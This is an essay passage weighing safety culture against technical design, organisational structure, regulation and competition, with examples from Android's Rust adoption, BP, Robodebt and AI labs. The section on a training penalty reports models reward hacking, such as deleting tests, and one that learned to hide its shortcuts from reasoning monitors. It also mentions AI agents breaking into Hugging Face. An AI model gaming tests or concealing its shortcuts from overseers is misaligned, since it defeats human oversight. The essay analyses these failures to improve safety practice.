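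Bengio assumes that influence runs mostly the other way, from the organisation to its staff. On this view, people who stay gradually adopt the company's assumptions, as newcomers do in Schein's account. Bengio says he once fell into motivated reasoning, playing down the dangers so he could continue the work he loved. The fatalism Coxon described could be another example. But Bengio made his career mainly in a university, so leaving a company doesn't guarantee clearer thinking.

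Amodei has a more optimistic theory of how culture forms, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, one careful company can change others by competing with them for staff.

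Mowshowitz likes this effect but sees a flaw. Candidates know that Anthropic hires for cultural fit, so they may praise a practice to get the job, which would give other companies a false idea of how much recruits care about it. He also objects that Anthropic's idea of the top is "woefully inadequate", and that by trying to lead, it encourages others to race towards more powerful AI as well. Amodei admits the tension, since he thinks a leading company has more influence on the others but also speeds up the field.

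However, if companies change in response to recruits' reasons for joining, they should also change in response to employees' reasons for leaving. Amodei's theory is therefore a reason for people to choose their employer carefully and be open about the choice, but not a reason to stay.

Some employees can leave an AI company without giving up their influence. Benton was about to join METR, an organisation that independently evaluates AI companies' systems, where his knowledge of Anthropic would still be useful. Evaluators only have this influence if companies give them access, and they can't change a training run as an employee can.

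The departures from OpenAI in 2024 offer a little evidence on who is right. If safety culture had left with the people who cared about it, OpenAI probably wouldn't have shelved a finished model over alignment tests two years later. But if those people had stayed, the company might have slowed down before its agents broke into Hugging Face. A fairer test would compare teams that lost a safety researcher for an unrelated reason, such as illness or a partner's new job in another city, with similar teams that lost nobody. If the teams that lost someone went on to approve riskier launches, that would suggest that safety researchers who stay do make launches safer.

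## When do technical design, regulation or competition matter more than culture?

Once a hazard has been designed out of a company's product, it matters less whether conscientious staff stay, because preventing that harm no longer depends on people behaving well every day. This is the engineer's argument against the cultural explanation. Other critics think that reporting lines, the law or the market determine how people behave, and that culture mostly follows.

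### Removing the hazard

Safety engineers rank ways of dealing with a hazard in a hierarchy of controls. The version used by the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health has five levels, from most to least reliable. The table applies them to a factory that cleans parts with a toxic solvent, and to an AI agent that might delete a company's customer records:

| Control | Toxic solvent | AI agent |
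|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Make parts that need no cleaning | Give the agent no access to the records |
| Substitution | Clean with soapy water | Let it work on a copy |
| Engineering controls | Enclose the machine and extract the fumes | Block deletion commands in software |
| Administrative controls | Train workers and limit their hours | Tell staff to check every command |
| Protective equipment | Issue respirators | Advise customers to keep their own copies |

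The lowest two levels rely on people to do the right thing every time. If a member of staff checks 500 of the agent's commands and gets each check right 99% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake is about 99%. If a better culture raises her accuracy to 99.9%, the chance falls to 39%. That is a big improvement, but it is still safer to use an agent that can't reach the records at all. Uber moved down the hierarchy when it disabled the Volvo's emergency braking and relied on the operator to watch the road.

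The chemist Trevor Kletz applied similar reasoning to whole factories after an explosion at Flixborough in England killed 28 people in 1974. His principle was "what you don't have, can't leak". Engineers now call this inherently safer design. It means keeping less of a dangerous substance, replacing it, using it under milder conditions, or simplifying the plant so there are fewer ways to make a mistake. Kletz pointed out that the chemical that leaked at Bhopal in 1984, killing thousands, was an intermediate that was convenient but not essential to store. With a much smaller stock, the same negligent managers could not have killed nearly as many people.

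Substitution can also replace one hazard with another. Manufacturers adopted CFCs in refrigerators because earlier coolants were poisonous or flammable, but CFCs turned out to damage the ozone layer. Sometimes the organisation wants the very practice that creates the hazard, as with Robodebt's income averaging.

### Android's memory flaws

Google's Android operating system is probably the best recent example of a design choice that worked without relying on each programmer's care. Much of Android is written in C and C++, languages that let a program write past the end of the memory reserved for a piece of data. If a programmer reserves space for ten characters and the program copies in twelve, the last two overwrite whatever is next to them. An attacker who chooses those characters carefully may be able to take over the phone. Rust, another language, rejects many such errors before the program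 can run, and stops the program if others occur while it is running.

Google concentrated on writing new code in safer languages. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Android's memory-safety flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 they made up less than 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time. The count is better evidence than the share, because the share can also fall when other flaws become more common.

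Android has about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google has found one memory-safety flaw, or 0.2 per million lines. Google's historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million. A rate based on one flaw is uncertain, but the upper end of a 95% confidence interval would be about 1.1 per million, roughly 900 times lower than the old rate. The Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws, and Google is assessing its own decision, but neither seems likely to account for a gap this large.

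Google also compared Rust and C++ changes of similar size by its Android developers. It had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones, and reviewers spent about 25% less time on Rust changes in general. Both sets of changes came from the same company, and many of the developers write both languages, so differences in culture can't explain much of the gap. However, Google did not assign the languages at random, so teams may have chosen Rust for easier tasks.

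Programmers' vigilance still matters for the roughly 4% of Android's Rust code that is in "unsafe" blocks, where programmers can do things the language normally forbids, such as controlling hardware directly. That is about 200,000 lines, which would contain about 200 flaws at the old C and C++ rate. The one flaw that Google found was in unsafe code. A separate protection in Android's memory system would have stopped attackers from exploiting it, and Google fixed it before release. Vander Stoep says the company is now preparing extra training on unsafe code. This training is an administrative control, but programmers need it for only about 4% of the code.

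Culture can help explain why Google chose Rust, paid for the training and kept going for years, while other organisations with the same option stayed with C++. It explains less about why the design worked, because a company that adopted Rust purely to save reviewers' time would get much the same protection. Managers also had to decide only once, whereas programmers would otherwise have had to be careful in every line.

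### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

Memory safety suits a technical solution because a computer can check precisely whether a program has broken the rules. Google had a very different experience when it trained an AI model not to take shortcuts.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. For example, a model told to fix a program so that it passes a set of tests might delete the tests instead. Researchers call this kind of shortcut reward hacking. Developers can penalise it during training, but they usually try to base the penalty on the model's actions, not its written reasoning, so that training doesn't encourage it to hide anything there.

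*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common.

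If those signs are a good measure of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the run by the model's vocabulary would have thought the problem was more than half solved, when it had got worse.

In a comparable run where the penalty didn't take the model's reasoning into account, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but it doesn't show that it caused the extra shortcuts. The affected run was small and not part of any product.

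This didn't require bad values on anyone's part at Google. The team reasonably wanted fewer shortcuts and set a penalty for them, but a technical mistake meant that the penalty trained the model to conceal them. A team that cared more about preventing shortcuts might have set a larger penalty and made the concealment worse.

Anthropic has made similar mistakes. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the company exposed the reasoning of its Claude Mythos Preview model to the training reward in about 8% of episodes. The same error affected two other models, and a separate error had already exposed one of those models' reasoning in far fewer episodes. Anthropic says safety is part of its purpose, so these errors are some evidence that a commitment to safety doesn't prevent technical mistakes. However, Redwood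 Research notes that protecting the reasoning was not a top priority for Anthropic, and does not take the errors as typical of Anthropic's safety work.

A simple check would probably have caught the larger error, which affected 8% of episodes. Someone who inspected 100 random episodes and knew what to look for would have had a 99.98% chance of seeing at least one faulty episode, but less than a 1% chance of catching the earlier error, which affected fewer than one episode in 10,000. Redwood Research also suggests an automatic test, in which a program changes only the model's reasoning and checks whether the reward changes. It estimates that one person could have built a reasonably reliable process in about two weeks.

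Culture explains the response to the mistake better than it explains the mistake itself. Both companies disclosed errors that outsiders would have struggled to discover, and staff had to notice those errors first. Redwood Research praises Anthropic for its openness and encourages it to continue.

### Could anything refute the reply?

In all these cases, organisations choose designs, pay for them, notice their faults and decide whether to disclose them, so a defender of culture can attribute the results to culture. But this risks the same circular reasoning as Seth's account of Facebook. If Google's success with Rust is taken as a sign of good culture, its training mistake as a lapse, and its disclosure of the mistake as a sign of good culture again, no evidence could count against the cultural explanation.

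Researchers could test the reply by rating software companies on how carefully they handled past bug reports, then tracking flaws in their software as they adopted Rust. If flaws fell by the same proportion in careful and careless companies, culture would have added little to the effect of the language. If careless companies kept switching off Rust's protections to meet deadlines, that would support the reply.

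Designs that organisations did not choose provide another test. In 1974 the United States began to require child-resistant packaging for most prescription medicines taken by mouth. The economist Gregory Rodgers estimated in 1996 that the packaging had reduced the death rate from these medicines among young children by up to 45%. Drug companies had to use it whatever their culture. Even if the regulator's culture produced the rule, the drug companies' own cultures were not the main cause of the reduction.

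Disclosure is harder to test because nobody can count the mistakes that companies don't report. An evaluator with access to several companies could plant harmless errors in test runs, with the consent of the companies' leaders, and record which teams reported them. If the teams with the best detection software always reported the most planted errors, whatever their climate scores, even noticing a mistake would depend largely on technical design.

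### Structure before culture

The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins, who has studied many industrial disasters, accepts that culture affects safety but thinks managers try to change it in the wrong way. The subtitle of his 2019 book *Organising for Safety* is "How structure creates culture". He sees culture as the way a group habitually does things, and thinks those habits depend on whom people report to and what their bosses reward.

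One of Hopkins's main examples is BP, whose Texas City refinery exploded in 2005, killing 15 people. BP was then decentralised, and its safety specialists and engineers answered to local managers who were under pressure to cut costs. A specialist who wanted an expensive repair therefore had to ask a manager whose results it would damage. Hopkins recommends that specialists report through their own line to an executive near the top, so that a site manager can't overrule them. BP created a powerful central safety function only after the Deepwater Horizon blowout killed 11 people in 2010.

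Redwood Research's guess about Anthropic is also structural. It suspects that many groups were building training environments separately and that nobody was responsible for making sure they all kept the reasoning hidden from the reward. If so, the remedy is to give somebody that job. A campaign to make everyone care more about the reasoning might leave each group assuming that another had checked.

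But leaders' beliefs also shape an organisation's structure. BP's leaders chose decentralisation, presumably because they believed that local managers ran things better, and it took more than one disaster to change their minds. A separate reporting line also achieves little if the person at the top doesn't want the information. Robodebt's lawyers had a proper channel for their advice, but some officials still looked for ways around it.

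The disagreement with Seth is partly about words, because he includes team structure in organisational culture, but it still affects what a manager should do first. A large company could test Hopkins's theory by changing the reporting lines of its safety staff in some randomly chosen divisions, running discussions about values in others, and leaving the rest unchanged. The theory predicts that staff in the first group would come to treat objections as normal, even though nobody had asked them to change their attitudes. If they raised no more objections than before, or raised more only where local managers had already welcomed objections, that would count against the theory.

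### Who takes the blame

The sociologist Susan Silbey argues in *Taming Prometheus*, a 2009 review, that talk about safety culture often reduces culture to the attitudes and behaviour of individuals, frequently those with the least authority. It leaves out differences in power and conflicts between legitimate interests. For example, a company that responds to an accident with a course on speaking up implies that the problem was workers not speaking up.

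Silbey's criticism fits much practice, including surveys that ask workers how careful they are. It fits the Tempe investigation less well, because the NTSB used "safety culture" mainly to draw attention to Uber's managers, which widened the blame beyond the operator. The criminal proceedings came closer to the pattern she describes. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

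Silbey still gives culture a role, but she thinks it emerges unpredictably from what people do, so managers can't adjust it like a machine to prevent accidents. Zohar and Polachek's experiment is some evidence against the strongest form of this view, because feedback to supervisors improved safety audits. But the feedback went to people with authority, as Silbey's argument suggests it should. One can also accept her account of power and still think culture matters, since a worker may stay silent from habit long after a threatening manager has left.

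### What the law can make people notice

Governments can penalise companies that won't restrain themselves, and privacy regulation offers the longest record of how companies respond. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), the law professors Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed leading corporate privacy officers in the United States. The officers said that executives had come to take privacy more seriously because the Federal Trade Commission was willing to punish unfair practices and state laws forced companies to tell customers about data breaches. The commission's standards were vague, which encouraged the officers to consider what customers would expect as well as what the rules required.

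Ari Waldman, another law professor, interviewed technologists for *Designing Without Privacy* (2018) and found that many had a much narrower idea of privacy than privacy officers did, often little more than giving users notice or keeping data secure. The officers' broader view rarely affected the technologists' designs. The law had changed who worked at these companies and what executives worried about, but engineers' habits seem to have changed much less.

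For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 people from 13 companies in 2023 to learn what had persuaded companies to spend more on responsible AI. The interviewees often named regulatory pressure and external cues, such as publicity and customers' demands, as the most powerful motives. The paper grouped company culture with influential individuals as one of four other themes. The remaining three were how a company was funded, whether the work helped it succeed, and how easy the work was.

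Every interviewee mentioned fear of bad publicity. Several kept examples of other companies' failures to show their managers, and one called this "the most effective thing". An interviewee at a manufacturer said that privacy and fairness, which colleagues already knew about, got a lot of support, while accountability, transparency and effects on workers were "murkier". Regulation could explain the difference, because laws on privacy and discrimination are older and clearer than laws on the other three. However, privacy and discrimination have also had more press coverage.

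The interviews are good evidence about what gets a budget approved, but weaker evidence that outside pressure matters more than culture, because Wang and colleagues recruited people who knew how their companies set priorities and asked them about past successes. It is easier to remember a scandal or a new law as the reason for a decision than to notice that managers had been willing to listen all along. The study also did not measure whether the extra spending reduced harm.

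Regulation can prompt companies to build up their expertise before it takes effect, and Deng and colleagues recommend that policymakers make use of this. They also want rules that companies can implement and that hold them to account for more than following procedures. Otherwise, the likely result is decoupling, where companies expand their compliance departments without changing their products.

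### When competition outweighs good intentions

Even a company that wants to be careful may think that it can't afford to. Suppose two companies share a market worth 100, and each must decide whether to do extra safety testing, which costs 5. If both make the same choice, each gets half the market. If only one skips the testing, it launches first and takes 80. Each company also cares about the harm it would cause by skipping the test, and treats that harm as a loss of 20:

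| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | 45 | 15 |
| Company skips | 60 | 30 |

Each company does better by skipping the test, whatever its rival does, so both skip it and end up with 30 each. Both would have preferred the outcome where they both test and get 45 each. A company with the same values and no rival would test, because the test costs 5 and the harm counts as 20.

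In this example, values still matter under competition, but a company has to care more about the harm before it will test. Without a rival, it will test if it counts the harm as more than 5, but a rival raises that threshold to 35. A fine of 20 for skipping the test would lower the threshold from 35 to 15, so both companies would test without any change in their values. The real sums are uncertain, and rivals who meet repeatedly may find ways to cooperate. Still, the example shows how staff at AI companies could sincerely want longer pauses than their employers have taken.

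In New York State, private garages test cars' emissions, and drivers want their cars to pass. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Manuel Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more local competitors passed cars at considerably higher rates, and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. The study was not an experiment, but its results fit the idea that competition rewards leniency when the pollution harms people other than the customer.

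The same industry provides evidence that the organisation influences behaviour. Lamar Pierce and Jason Snyder found in 2008 that inspectors who worked at more than one garage adjusted their pass rates to match each garage's norm. The inspectors' characters didn't change between garages, so something about the garage changed what they did. It could have been shared habits, a manager's instructions or the way the garage paid them, and most people would call only the shared habits culture.

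Competition can also reward responsible work. One of Wang and colleagues' interviewees worked at a small hiring company whose clients could not risk using biased software, and said the company would not make a profit without those clients' trust. Other companies lacked the money to compete on AI that needs the most computing power, so they used responsible AI to stand out. Competition therefore seems most likely to override good intentions when customers can't see the harm or don't suffer from it. The arrival of generative AI made more people at one large company aware of the risks, but the interviewee there said the concern "got less momentum than the business".

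### Where the remedies conflict

The views lead to different advice for a company whose AI agent can change customers' records:

| What matters most | What to change first |
|---|---|
| Technical design | Take away the agent's access, or let it work only on copies |
| Structure | Let a security team outside the product division block a release |
| Power | Let the staff who supervise the agent stop it and refuse an unsafe workload |
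| Regulation | Require independent tests and reports of serious incidents, with penalties |
| Competition | Hold every rival to the same standard before launch |
| Culture | Get managers to welcome reports of faults and act on them |

A company could adopt several of these together, but they sometimes conflict. A designer who has removed a hazard will want few exceptions, because each one could let the hazard return. Someone who relies on staff's judgement will want them to be free to depart from the design, as village officials in India did when they approved rations after a failed fingerprint check. Which is better depends on whether the designers could foresee the difficult cases. Programmers know in advance that no program should write outside its own memory, but nobody can list every reason why a fingerprint might not scan.

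Hopkins wants to centralise safety under specialists with independent authority, but developers who already think of harm as another team's job may then feel even less responsible for it. Seth would rather keep engineers in regular contact with users. A company can do both, but engineers who hear users' complaints directly may still lack the authority to delay a launch.

Regulation can reduce competition. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, led about a third of the apps in Google's store to leave and halved the number of new ones. Having fewer rivals may help if rivalry makes companies cut corners, but it also leaves fewer alternatives for customers who would punish a bad company by switching. Rivals could avoid the dilemma in the testing example by agreeing to slow down together, but competition law may forbid such an agreement.

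The sharpest conflict is between punishing mistakes and finding out about them. One interviewee told Wang and colleagues that even a weak lawsuit could reveal embarrassing documents once lawyers could demand them. Another said their company worked on responsible AI but was too afraid of criticism to say so in public. Such fear can lead a company to fund safety work, but it can also discourage staff from writing down what they find. Google's training run had a similar result. When the penalty reached the model's reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts less often but showed more signs of taking them.

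Aviation regulators have made it safer for pilots to admit their mistakes by separating reports from punishment. Since the 1970s, NASA has collected confidential reports of safety problems from American pilots and others. The Federal Aviation Administration will generally not impose a penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.
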